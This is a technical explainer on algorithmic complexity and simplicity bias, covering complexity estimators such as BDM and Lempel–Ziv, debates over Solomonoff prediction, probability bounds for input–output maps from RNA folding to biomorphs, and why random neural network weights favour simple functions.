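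There are about 27 trillion five-state Turing machines. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues covered them all in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2014), using shortcuts to reduce the number they had to run. They produced a table of complexity values for every binary string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits. Extending the table much further isn't practical because, according to a 2012 preprint of the paper, an exponential increase in computing power would increase the length and number of strings only linearly.

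We can't always tell whether a machine will halt. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* explains that the method uses known limits on running time where they exist and an educated guess elsewhere.

The estimates vary much more finely than Lempel–Ziv values, but much of the variation reflects length. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* gives one ranking from small machines in which shorter strings came before longer ones, except that 0101010 and 1010101 came four places ahead of the other strings of length 7. Among the remaining strings of each length up to 8, those of all 0s and all 1s came first.

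The block decomposition method extends the table to longer strings. It cuts a string into blocks short enough to look up and computes

BDM(x) = sum over distinct blocks of (table value + log₂ of the number of times the block occurs).

Split into four-bit blocks, the alternating string is 0101 repeated four times, so its BDM is the table value of 0101 plus 2. The parity string is 0110 1001 1001 0110, which has two distinct blocks that each occur twice, so its BDM is the sum of the table values of 0110 and 1001, plus 1 for each.

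The block 1001 is 0110 with every bit flipped, but the formula adds the full complexity of both. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that would count one block in full and then add only the complexity of the instruction that turns it into the other. It would also look for similarities between the programs that generate the blocks. The paper's example is a pair of cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a fixed rule. Two rules that differ in a single bit can produce patterns with no obvious relation, so describing one pattern in terms of the other may take many bits even though describing one rule in terms of the other takes few.

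Sakabe and colleagues prove that the new value is lower than the old one when these savings exceed certain overheads. To get the savings, we need tables that estimate how hard each block or program is to produce from another. If those estimates are too low, the method will find relations that don't exist. Choosing the best set of blocks to describe directly is NP-hard, so large cases need approximations. The paper gives a plan for building the tables but no working implementation.

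A lower value isn't necessarily more accurate, because BDM can already be far too low. It counts how often each block occurs but ignores the order of the blocks. A parity table of a million bits contains only the blocks 0110 and 1001, equally often. Shuffling these blocks at random almost always gives a string whose shortest program is about 262,000 bits long. Both strings still have the same BDM, which is the sum of the table values for the two blocks plus 34.

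With four-bit blocks, the BDM of a string of that length can't exceed the sum of all 16 table values plus 224, however random the string is. Longer or overlapping blocks reduce the problem, but any fixed block size still limits the number of distinct blocks. When Sakabe and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two versions, they first add an allowance to both for reconstructing the whole object, which would have to cover the missing information about the order of the blocks. BDM values can help rank objects of the same size, but they aren't reliable counts of bits.

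### Repetition or algorithmic structure

Zenil objects mainly that Lempel–Ziv and similar measures detect statistical repetition but miss structure that only a program can express. He argues in his review that compression behaves like Shannon entropy and that compressors give most short strings the same few values. C_LZ supports the second point, since it takes only about a dozen values on 16-bit strings. This matters in practice because many of the generators that researchers study have outputs of only 30 to 100 bits.

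The comparison with entropy is fair for the digits of π but too strong in general. Exactly half the entries in a parity table are always 1s, but the table's Lempel–Ziv complexity falls further below that of coin flips as the table grows. In response to concerns about their choice of measure, Dingle and colleagues report that their main results also hold with other measures. They don't claim to detect pseudorandom structure, so their predictions exclude maps that produce a lot of it.

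Measures based on small Turing machines do better on short strings, but their advantage shrinks when we combine blocks to measure longer ones. Sakabe and colleagues acknowledge that for large objects and a fixed block size, both versions of BDM approach a measure based on block entropy unless the new version finds something to reuse. Either method would rate a million binary digits of π as random, because each short block occurs about as often as in coin flips. So neither approach has a general way to detect hidden programs in long outputs. The disagreement matters most for strings of up to a few dozen bits, where the table or a few blocks from it can separate outputs that share a Lempel–Ziv value.

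### Whether the choice of machine makes "simple" arbitrary

All these measures stand in for K(x), which itself depends on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem bounds the effect of that choice by a constant, but this is little help with short strings, whose complexities may differ by less than that constant.

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, made a more basic objection in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), arguing that Solomonoff's predictors don't justify preferring simple explanations. These predictors give short programs more weight and are guaranteed to do well on any computable source. Sterkenburg showed that they are also weighted mixtures of all sources that a program can approximate, a description that doesn't involve program length. Choosing a universal machine then amounts to choosing the weights. The guarantee comes from giving every such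 source some weight, so it is no reason to give short programs more.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the predictor's success to universal dominance: for each rival in its class, the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. The paper finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. It also warns that invariance up to a constant falls far short of guaranteeing the same predictions.

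Defenders can answer that predictors built on different machines eventually agree as data accumulate. They usually answer another objection, that the predictor is uncomputable, by proposing a computable approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that these two answers conflict. No computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the predictor, so someone who uses one can't rely on the eventual agreement.

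Another response is to look for a natural machine. In *Stationary algorithmic probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller started from the idea that contrived machines should be hard to imitate. He considered a process in which universal machines randomly imitate one another, and asked how often each would appear in the long run. If those frequencies converged, they would give every machine a weight that didn't depend on an initial choice. Müller proved that they don't converge for the set of all machines, and he argued that other attempts to remove the constants would fail too. Restricting the set of machines can help, but the weights then depend on the restriction we choose.

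*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) takes a more optimistic view, based on experiments. It compared how often small Turing machines and cellular automata produced each four-bit string, and found a strong correlation between the two sets of frequencies. It suggested that this might lead to a definition of complexity for short strings without an arbitrary constant. It also cited, as support for the method, the fact that strings were grouped with their reversals and with their bit-flipped versions. The grouping with reversals is weak evidence, because a full list of Turing machines contains the mirror image of each one, so a string and its reversal must come out equally often on a symmetrical tape. The correlation between the two systems is more informative, but researchers chose both for their simple rules, so it doesn't show what happens with an arbitrary universal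 machine.

Musat mentions a proposal by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland (2026) to measure program length relative to all the information that already exists at a given point. A string that is common in the world's records can then have a short program, because the program may copy it. This gives a reason to prefer some machines over others when the aim is to predict the world. But the measure would be unsuitable for testing whether an RNA map favours regular shapes, because common shapes would count as simple for being common.

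Measuring a generator doesn't require solving Sterkenburg's problem. If a researcher fixes a measure with a short description before looking at the outputs, nobody can have built the favoured outputs into it. Any relation between that measure and the output probabilities is then a fact about the generator, even if the measure doesn't capture simplicity in a deeper sense. The relation is more convincing if it also holds for measures based on different ideas.

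### Defining simplicity by frequency

The coding theorem method can break this rule because it defines complexity by frequency. If we plotted the output frequencies of all five-state Turing machines against complexities estimated from the same machines, every point would lie on a straight line, whatever the machines produced. The relabelled code from the section on decoders would also give a straight line. It prints the irregular string half the time, so the method would assign that string a complexity of 1 bit and the most regular string 3 bits.

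The coding theorem, which supporters of the method can cite, guarantees that frequency and program length agree only if the reference machine is additively optimal. *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity* uses this term for a machine whose complexities exceed those of any other machine in its class by at most a constant. A list of five-state machines, each counted once, isn't a universal machine that reads random programs, so we can't use the theorem to determine how close its frequencies come to 2^−K(x).

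We avoid circularity if we take the complexities from Turing machines and the frequencies from a different generator, such as RNA folding. The relabelled code would fail this test. But a positive result shows only that the two generators favour the same outputs. To conclude that these outputs are simple, we need evidence that doesn't come from counting how often they appear.

The 2023 psychology study that describes the halting rules sampled nearly three trillion Turing machines and recorded each one's instructions and output. A researcher can therefore look up the smallest sampled machine that prints a given string, whose size is literally a program length. The measure is coarse because the machines have only 1 to 5 states, but it can still test the coding theorem's prediction that the most frequent strings have the shortest programs.

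A milder form of circularity can affect any measure. If someone tries six measures and reports the one for which probability falls most steeply as complexity rises, they have used the output frequencies to choose the measure.

### Which measures to pair

For strings of up to about 12 bits, the table from small Turing machines and C_LZ work well together, provided the frequencies being tested come from another generator. For longer strings, C_LZ is the better main measure, and BDM is a reasonable second one if all the strings have the same length. The share of 1s should be reported alongside these measures. If the fall in probability with complexity disappears among strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the generator favours unbalanced strings and may have no preference for patterns. Running the chosen measures on a stretch of π is also useful, because it shows how they score a string that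 has a short program but no visible repetition.

Boolean functions need one measure of description length and one of sensitivity. For up to four inputs, the length of the shortest formula is a practical measure of description length, provided the permitted operations are stated. For more inputs, C_LZ averaged over the order of the variables can replace it. Short programs and low sensitivity usually occur together, but parity has a short program and the highest possible sensitivity, so it can help show which of the two a generator favours. If a generator produces parity no more often than irregular functions whose outputs are also half 1s, it probably favours low sensitivity rather than short programs in general. C_LZ is unsuitable for this comparison with only four inputs, because it rates parity as more complex than some irregular truth tables.

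For image classifiers, the normalised effective degree along lines between real images is a practical starting point. It works well alongside the image version of sensitivity, which is the fraction of small random changes to an image that change the predicted class. A classifier that gives every image the same label looks perfectly simple on both measures, so results should also include the share of images in each predicted class. Applying Lempel–Ziv to a list of predicted labels is less useful, because a collection of images has no natural order and the result mostly reflects how often each label occurs.

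A low effective degree doesn't mean a classifier has learned the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues report that penalising a high degree during training can backfire when an unreliable feature is simpler than the right one. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them might well have a lower effective degree than one that recognises the animal.

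## Predicting and testing the bias in a given generator

Once we have a measure of simplicity, we can ask how steeply a generator's output probabilities should fall as complexity rises. The coding theorem doesn't give this slope for a folding RNA molecule or a financial model, because its proof assumes a machine that can simulate its own programs. Dingle and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the generator produce the outputs and using a universal computer only to describe them.

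### An upper bound for ordinary maps

The conditional complexity K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a universal computer already given the map f and a number n. The number n fixes the set of inputs, such as all strings of n bits. If x is a likely output, we can build a short program for it in three steps.

1. Run the map on every input and count how often each output appears. This gives a table of all the outputs with their probabilities.
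2. Lay the outputs end to end on the line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch of length P(x). Write the midpoint of x's stretch in binary. Round −log₂ P(x) up to a whole number, add one, and keep that many digits after the point. They form the codeword for x in the Shannon–Fano–Elias code.
3. Give the computer this codeword. It rebuilds the table, finds the stretch that contains the number, and prints x.

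In the logic example from the first section, "always true" has probability 680/4,096. −log₂ of that is about 2.6, which rounds up to 3, so its codeword has 3 + 1 = 4 digits. If its stretch comes first, it runs from 0 to 0.166. The midpoint is 0.083, and its first four binary digits after the point give the codeword 0001. "Copy a" has a probability of 4%, so its codeword needs six digits.

The codeword is always shorter than −log₂ P(x) + 2 bits, and the instructions for the three steps have the same length for every x. So there is a constant c such that

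K(x|f,n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c, or equivalently P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + c).

For a large map, the first step could take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length. The step must still finish, and it does, because every input of an ordinary map gives an output.

The bound describes x relative to the map. The relabelled code from the section on decoders prints an irregular 32-bit string half the time. This doesn't break the bound, because a computer that holds the code's table needs only one bit to pick out the string. To get a bound on K(x) itself, we have to add the cost of describing the map:

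K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + a constant.

If K(f) and K(n) are small compared with K(x), the two complexities nearly agree, and the bound no longer depends on the details of the map. Maps that meet this condition are called limited-complexity maps.

This result gives an upper bound on an output's probability but no lower bound. On a universal machine, the shortest program for x is one of the possible random inputs, so x has a probability of at least 2^−K(x). An RNA map takes nucleotide sequences as inputs rather than programs, so it may produce a simple output rarely or never. The evidence for simplicity bias is that some simple outputs have probabilities far above the average, rising towards the line on the graph. It isn't enough for every point to lie below the line, because a map that makes all its outputs equally likely also satisfies the bound.

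### Slope and offset

Because K(x) is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace the bound with a working form,

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They present this step as an assumption to test, since no theorem says that a compression measure must follow K(x) closely. On a graph of log₂ P(x) against K̃(x), the working form is a straight line with slope −a.

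We can estimate a without sampling the map. A computer that holds the map can identify any output by its position in the list of all N_O outputs, which takes about log₂ N_O bits, and most outputs can't be identified with many fewer. The most complex outputs should therefore have a conditional complexity near log₂ N_O, while the compression measure gives them its largest value, max K̃. The slope converts one scale into the other:

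a = log₂(N_O) / max K̃.

With the default b = 0, the line falls from a probability of 1 at zero complexity to 1/N_O, the average probability of an output, at the highest complexity.

The financial model, for example, simulates a price that random noise moves up and down while a steady pull draws it back toward a long-run average. At each of 40 time steps, the output records a 1 if the price is above a fixed level and a 0 otherwise. The noise can take steps of any size, so all 2^40 strings are possible and log₂ N_O is 40. Dingle and colleagues give the slope *a* as 0.60, which implies a maximum complexity of 40/0.60, or about 67. A 40-bit string can't need 67 bits, so the Lempel–Ziv value is not a count of bits, and the slope *a* corrects for this.

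For a string with K̃ = 20, the default line gives a bound of 2^−12, or one in 4,096. Sampled data gave b = −4.38, which raises the bound by a factor of 21, to 2^(−12 + 4.38), or about 0.005. The offset doesn't affect comparisons between strings, because ten more units of complexity divide the bound by 2^6 = 64 for any b. With this offset, the bound exceeds 1 below a complexity of about 7, so it is useless for the simplest strings. Some later papers write the exponent with +b, so anyone comparing published values should check the sign.

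### A checklist of conditions

Dingle and colleagues restrict the prediction to maps that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What to check | A map that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limited-complexity map | The map's rules, constants and tables take far fewer bits than a typical output | A large table of random entries |
| Many more inputs than outputs | Inputs have room to spread unevenly | The typewriter, with one input per text |
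| Many outputs | Complexity has a wide enough range to show a trend | RNA of about 10 nucleotides |
| Nonlinearity | The map does more than add up its inputs | A map that deletes two of four bits |
| Few pseudorandom outputs | Short programs don't produce many patternless-looking strings | A random-number generator |

The derivation depends mostly on the first condition, which is also the hardest to satisfy literally. RNA folding programs use tables of measured bond energies that take far more than the 110 bits that encode a structure of 55 nucleotides. Dingle and colleagues count the map as simple because these rules stay the same length however long the molecule is, so the outputs would eventually be longer than the rules. They call it perhaps surprising that the bound works so well on systems far from the limit of long outputs. Its success on small systems is therefore an experimental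 finding that the proof doesn't guarantee.

The fourth condition depends on the arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 2, a linear map sends the same number of inputs to every output it can reach, so there is no bias. In ordinary arithmetic, adding up ten coin flips is also linear, but the total 5 comes up 252 times as often as the total 0. Counting the inputs that lead to each of a few outputs is a safer check than asking whether the formula is linear.

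### Four maps that follow the prediction

The 2018 paper's main tests cover four quite different maps.

| Map | Inputs | Number sampled | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequences of 55 nucleotides | 20,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Circadian rhythm | 15 parameters with 8 values each | 1,000,000 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Financial model | Random noise over 40 time steps | 1,000,000 | 0.60 | −4.38 |
| L-systems | Rules of up to 9 symbols | All valid rules | 0.13 | 2.41 |

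There are about 10^33 RNA sequences of this length and about 10^13 structures, so 20,000 draws are too few to estimate probabilities by counting. Dingle and colleagues instead used a separate algorithm to estimate how many sequences fold into each structure they had drawn. They calculated the slope from an earlier estimate of the number of structures and from the highest complexity among 250 random strings in the same format. The resulting line closely followed the upper edge of the points. Setting b to 0 raises the line about ninefold, but they still considered the prediction reasonable.

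The circadian map consists of nine differential equations for the daily cycle of a cell. Its inputs are 15 parameters, each multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 2. Its output is a 50-bit string that records whether the concentration of the final product is rising or falling at each time point. Most points from random draws lay within a factor of 10 to 100 of the line. That is close when probabilities range over several powers of ten, but too loose to rank two outputs of similar complexity.

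L-systems are rewriting rules that draw branching plants, and each output records the shape of a tree as a walk up and down its branches. For L-systems, as for the circadian map, the number of outputs and the maximum complexity came from the outputs themselves, so the slope was only partly predicted in advance. The offset always came from sampled data, using the highest probability found at the most common complexity value in three of the maps and a fit in the circadian map. The tests therefore check whether the upper edge of the points is straight and has roughly the predicted slope.

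### Strong bias without simplicity

A map that fails the first condition can strongly favor some outputs without favoring simple ones. One example is a matrix map, which multiplies a column of 32 input bits by a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries are +1 or −1, then writes a 1 for each sum that is zero or more and a 0 for each negative sum. With randomly chosen entries, more than half of the one billion sampled inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, a concentration like that of the RNA map, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity.

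The matrix holds 1,024 random bits, and each output has only 32. Which outputs come up often depends on the matrix's entries, just as the relabelled code's most frequent output depended on its table.

Dingle and colleagues then simplified the map without changing its form by using circulant matrices, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The first row and a short rule therefore describe the whole matrix. They generated 25,000 such 20 × 20 matrices. Outputs from random inputs were clearly simpler than the average possible output only when the first row was very simple. An irregular first row of 20 entries takes about as many bits to describe as an output, so a map built from one isn't simple compared with its outputs.

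This is the most direct evidence for the role of the map's complexity, since the size of the matrix and the way it acts on inputs stay fixed. However, the slope formula gave the wrong slope for a simple 32 × 32 circulant matrix, so Dingle and colleagues fitted one instead. They suggest this happened because a large share of inputs gave a string of all 0s. No theory yet predicts how simple a map must be before the bias appears.

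### Simple outputs that are rare

Graphs of probability against complexity are usually triangular, because complex outputs are all rare while simple ones range from very common to very rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses the complexity of the inputs to explain the simple but rare outputs in the lower corner of the triangle.

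We can identify an input p by giving its output x and then its position among the inputs that lead to x. If there are M such inputs, the position takes at most log₂ M bits, so

K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + log₂ M + a constant.

For inputs of n bits, M is P(x) × 2^n. Substituting this and rearranging gives a lower bound on the output's probability:

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x|f,n) − [n − K(p|f,n)] − a constant).

The term in square brackets is the input's randomness deficit, the number of bits by which the input falls short of being patternless. If even one input that produces x is patternless, its deficit is near zero and P(x) must be close to the upper bound. A simple output can therefore be rare only if every input that produces it has some pattern.

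Most inputs have almost no pattern, which limits the total probability of the rare simple outputs. Only about one input in 2^Δ has a deficit of Δ bits or more, so outputs at least Δ bits below the line have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ + 1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about 0.2%, ignoring the constant. A random draw will therefore usually land near the line, even if most of the outputs on the list lie far below it.

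For RNA of 15 nucleotides, it was possible to fold all of the roughly one billion sequences, which gave 346 structures. Two of them have the same estimated complexity (brackets mark bonded nucleotides and dots mark unbonded ones):

`((.(.(...).).))`

`.((.((...)).)).`

The second structure is about 560 times as likely as the first. The first relies on isolated bonds, which are less stable than bonds stacked next to each other, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it. The most complex sequence that produces the first structure has an estimated complexity of 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 bits for the second.

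The paper's other example is a machine with five internal states that reads 30 bits and writes 30 bits. Fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s is a simple string, but the machine rarely produces it because five states are too few to count to fifteen. The full coding theorem rules out such cases because a universal computer can count.

Including the complexity of the inputs reduced the scatter for both of these maps, and slightly for a very small neural network. Predicting with input complexity generally requires listing every input, so the method suits small maps. The limit on the combined probability needs only a sample, and it roughly held in all eight maps the paper checked.

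*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) measured how much these outputs harm prediction. For each pair of outputs, the test was to guess that the simpler one was more likely, or to choose at random if they were equally complex. Each percentage comes from 10,000 pairs.

| Map | Correct, outputs drawn through the map | Correct, outputs picked uniformly |
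|---|---|---|
| Five-state machine | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA, 35 nucleotides | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomials | 82% | 73% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The 63% is the most reliable figure in the last column because the lists of outputs for the other three maps came from partial samples, which miss many rare outputs and make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

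A simple output can be rare for several reasons. In the World Bank data, a 1 marks a value above the average of its series. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both had the same low complexity, because steady growth produces the first string while the second needs one isolated low value. A generator can also produce 0s more often than 1s, but complexity measures give a string and its bit-flipped version the same value. The biased die in an earlier section is an extreme case, since its most likely and least likely outputs are both constant strings. A coarse complexity measure can also give the same value to strings whose true complexities differ.

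By contrast, a measure that misses patterns in a common output overrates its complexity, which moves its point to the right and may put it above the line. Points above the line therefore suggest hidden structure or a complicated map, while points far below it suggest outputs that are hard for the map to produce.

### The same formula with and without bias

*Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* shows how much the bias depends on the choice of inputs. Its main example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x). The study drew a million pairs of μ and a starting value, discarded the first 50 steps and recorded whether each of the next 25 values was at least 0.5.

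| Range of μ | Fitted slope of log₁₀ P(x) | Mean complexity of a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −0.18 | 3.4 bits |
| 3 to 4 | −0.17 | 10.3 bits |
| 3.57 to 4 | −0.04 | 14.1 bits |
| 4 only | 0.02 | 16.4 bits |

Strings of 25 coin flips averaged 16.2 bits on the same scale. The first two rows have almost the same slope, but their typical outputs differ greatly.

Much of the bias in the first row comes from the range of μ. When μ is below 2 the string is all 0s, and when it is between 2 and about 3.3 the string is all 1s, so around 80% of draws give a constant string. The study acknowledges that some preference for simple strings was therefore predictable. The less obvious finding is that the upper edge falls roughly exponentially across the remaining strings. The study doesn't claim to have shown that algorithmic information theory explains this pattern.

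Two related formulas, the Gauss and sine maps, also showed simplicity bias, with fitted slopes of −0.13 and −0.17. The Bernoulli map, which doubles a number and drops the whole part, has no bias. Each doubling moves the next binary digit of the starting number to the front, so the output is a stretch of that number's digits, and a random starting number makes every string equally likely. The closely related tent map has no strong bias either.

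### Biological structures

In biology, the inputs are genomes, the outputs are the forms they produce, and random mutations sample the genomes. Natural selection can act only on forms that have already appeared. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) argues that simple and symmetric forms are common partly because mutations produce them more often.

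They examined 34,287 protein complexes, which are clusters of protein molecules bound to one another. They measured complexity by counting the distinct kinds of binding surface each complex needs. The most common complexes needed few kinds, and complexes of six units were far more symmetric than the full range of possible six-unit complexes.

Selection for symmetry could also produce this pattern. To separate the two explanations, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of polyominoes, shapes made from square tiles whose sides stick together according to a genome of 0s and 1s. Every shape with 16 tiles had the same, maximal fitness. Of the 13,079,255 possible shapes of this size, 17 have the two highest kinds of symmetry, so picking one uniformly at random would give one of these 17 about once in 770,000 attempts. In the simulations, these 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took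 over the populations. Selection favored shapes with 16 tiles, but it can't explain why some of these equally fit shapes appeared more often than others.

The choice of measure makes the polyomino result less surprising. Each binding surface requires part of the genome to take particular values, so a shape with few surfaces leaves more of the genome free and, by the codeword-length argument, should be common. The symmetry counts are stronger evidence because symmetry is a standard of simplicity defined without reference to the genome. Johnston and colleagues also report similar behaviour with other complexity measures.

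Tests of the bias in RNA use Lempel–Ziv complexity and compare how often structures occur in nature and in random samples. In one database, 40,554 natural RNA sequences of 30 nucleotides fold into only 17,603 of about three million possible structures. The frequencies of these structures had a correlation of 0.71 with those from random sequences. For 932 natural sequences of 100 nucleotides, grouped into a few broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 parameters, five million random settings produced simple time curves most often, and the curve of normal yeast was the simplest and most likely.

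Selection still matters in each of these cases, and the databases reflect what biologists have chosen to study as well as what exists. Johnston and colleagues think the close numerical match between proteins and polyominoes is partly due to chance. They expect the argument to apply less to traits shaped by many genes of small effect, where variation may be spread more evenly.

Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, checked every input of a larger generator, which produces biomorphs. These are branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised to illustrate evolution, and nine whole-number genes determine each one. The 46,118,408 genomes in the chosen range give about ten million distinct figures. Some figures were simple and rare, but none were complex and frequent.

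Part of the bias comes from the drawing procedure. The ninth gene sets the number of drawing stages, and a figure drawn in few stages doesn't use some of the other genes. Each unused gene can take any of seven values without changing the figure, which multiplies the number of genomes that produce it by seven. A bias towards simple figures still remained when Martin and colleagues fixed the ninth gene at its highest value, partly because many different genomes draw overlapping lines that look like a single line.

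### Running the test on a new generator

The same procedure works for most generators whose outputs can be written as strings.

1. Before drawing anything, fix the distribution of inputs, the encoding of outputs and the complexity measure.
2. Estimate the number of outputs and the maximum complexity, calculate a, and draw the line with b = 0. If the format allows only certain strings, use random strings in that format to find the maximum.
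3. Draw random inputs and count how often each output appears. A hundred appearances give a probability to within about 10%, so measuring a probability of one in 10,000 that well takes a million draws.
4. Plot log₂ P(x) against K̃(x), and make a separate histogram of the complexity of all draws.
5. Repeat both graphs for comparison maps.

One useful comparison is with a shuffled map, which keeps the list of probabilities but assigns them to the outputs at random. It has exactly as much bias as the original but no systematic preference for simple outputs. If the original graph looks no different from several shuffled ones, the generator is like the random matrix. The share of correct guesses about pairs is a convenient statistic because it can be computed without a or b, and a shuffled map should score about 50%. The complexity histogram can also be compared with one made from random strings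 in the same format. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* suggests that this may be the quickest test.

To test whether the bias favours simplicity, the shuffling has to break the link between P(x) and K̃(x). Martin and colleagues used a randomised map to study the effects of mutations. It changed which genomes produced each figure but kept the number of genomes per figure the same. This leaves P(x) and K̃(x) unchanged for every figure, so the map can't be used for that test.

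#### Outputs seen only once

Rare outputs cause the most common error. In a million draws, an output that appears once gets an estimated probability of one in a million, even if its true probability is one in a billion. Outputs that never appear aren't on the graph, so the rare outputs that are on it have overestimated probabilities and form a flat band along the bottom.

In the financial model, the line with the fitted offset falls below one in a million at a complexity of about 40, while the maximum complexity is about 67. Any string more complex than 40 will land above the line if it appears even once in a million draws, so the sample can test only the simpler part of the range. The same sampling limit may partly explain the mismatch in slope for the logistic map, where the prediction was a = 1, or −0.30 on a log₁₀ scale, but the fit gave −0.18.

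A simple remedy is to use the first half of the sample to find outputs and the second half to estimate their probabilities. An output that appeared in the first half by luck will usually not appear in the second. It also helps to restrict any fit to outputs that appear at least about ten times.

#### Patterns that come from the encoding

If the time points are close together, the rising-or-falling encoding turns almost any smooth curve into long runs of 1s and 0s, which gives a compressible string whatever the equations are. The choice of threshold also affects the strings. The study of one-dimensional systems used 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 for the Gauss map because 0.5 would have given too many strings of all 0s. A result is more convincing if it holds when the threshold and time step are changed.

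An encoding can also hide simplicity, for example by including measurement noise, as Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*. By the theorem they cite, randomly flipping 1% of the bits in a perfectly regular string of 10,000 bits adds roughly 800 bits of complexity. They also compared three ways of storing the same time series before compressing them. The ranking of the series hardly changed, but the absolute values did, so a and b from one encoding shouldn't be reused with another.

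Computer arithmetic can create a bias that the mathematical map doesn't have. A standard floating-point number holds 53 binary digits, and the Bernoulli map uses up one at each step. If a simulation starts from a fraction with 53 digits and discards the first 50 steps, at most three digits are left, and the rest of the output is 0s. The graph would then show an extreme preference for simple strings.

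#### Fitting the line afterwards

If b can be chosen freely, a line can always be raised above every point, and if a is free too, the line can follow almost any sloping edge. Several published lines were fitted this way. The one for biomorphs is meant to illustrate the trend and isn't a perfect upper bound, and Johnston and colleagues describe some of theirs only as possible bounds. Such graphs can show that complex outputs are rare, but they don't test the formula for the slope.

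Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, made a stricter prediction by setting a = 1 and b = 0 in advance and using 2^−K̃(x) as the probability of each of 17 broad shapes of RNA with 100 nucleotides. The correlation with the measured probabilities was 0.74. With only 17 shapes, a few common ones can account for much of the correlation, and the authors warn that individual predictions are sometimes quite poor. If a generator's offset has to be estimated from data, the resulting line should be tested on a fresh batch of draws.

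## Why many weight settings give the same simple function

The decoder with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 printed A half the time because it stopped after one bit and left the rest of its input unread. A neural network's architecture similarly maps weights to functions, but a network has no stop symbol and uses all of its weights every time it computes an answer. Its free bits, the counterpart of the decoder's unread bits, therefore have to be weights that enter the calculation without affecting the result.

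Suppose an architecture has 20 weights of one bit each, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings. If fixing 5 of the weights is enough to make the network compute a function f, the other 15 can take any values, so f has at least 2^15 = 32,768 settings. If a function g requires fixing 12 weights, the other 8 are free, so g has at least 2^8 = 256 settings. When the weights are chosen uniformly at random, the probability P(f) that the network computes f is therefore at least 1/32, and P(g) is at least 1/4,096.

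These are only minimum values, because fixing a different set of weights may produce the same function, just as an output may have several codewords.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the role of free bits with a machine that ignores everything after the first END marker in its input. The machine favours short descriptions just as a decoder favours short codewords. But if we list every valid description once and pick from the list, that advantage disappears because no bits are ignored.

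### The cost of switching units off

A typical network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds a further weight called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. If a function needs only a few of the units, the incoming weights of the others can take any values as long as their outgoing weights are 0. Otherwise, the outputs of the unneeded units would reach the next layer and change the result.

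Consider a network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output. It has 1,201 weights, including biases.

| Hidden units needed | Weights fixed to compute the function | Weights fixed at 0 to silence other units | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 97 | 1,067 |
| 10 | 121 | 90 | 990 |
| 50 | 601 | 50 | 550 |
| 100 | 1,201 | 0 | 0 |

Each additional unit required to compute a function fixes 11 more weights. If a weight can take four values, each additional unit lowers the guaranteed probability by a factor of 4^11, or about four million. This guarantee is conservative because any three of the hundred units could compute a three-unit function. There are 970,200 ways to assign them, which raises the guaranteed probability from 2^−268 to about 2^−248.

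Silencing unused units fixes more weights in deeper networks, because the weight from every unused unit in the first hidden layer to every active unit in the second must be 0. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore also consider networks in which each hidden unit has a scaling weight that multiplies its weighted sum. Setting the scale and the bias to 0 makes the unit's output 0, so its outgoing weights can take any value, as can its incoming ones.

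Their theorem compares a wide "student" network with a narrower "teacher" of the same depth that computes the target function. It assumes that every weight takes one of Q values, including 0, and that the student's weights are drawn uniformly from those values. The activation function must give 0 when its input is 0. Let d be the width of a layer in the student and d\* its width in the teacher, with a subscript for the layer. For the target function f,

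P(f) ≥ Q^−F,

where the number of fixed weights F is

- the sum over layers of d\*ₗ × dₗ₋₁ + d\*ₗ for an ordinary network;
- the sum over layers of d\*ₗ × d\*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ for a network with scaling weights.

The proof counts fixed weights as in the table above. For a student with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, and a teacher with two hidden layers of 10, F is 1,221 without scaling and 612 with it. The student has more than 11,000 weights in both cases.

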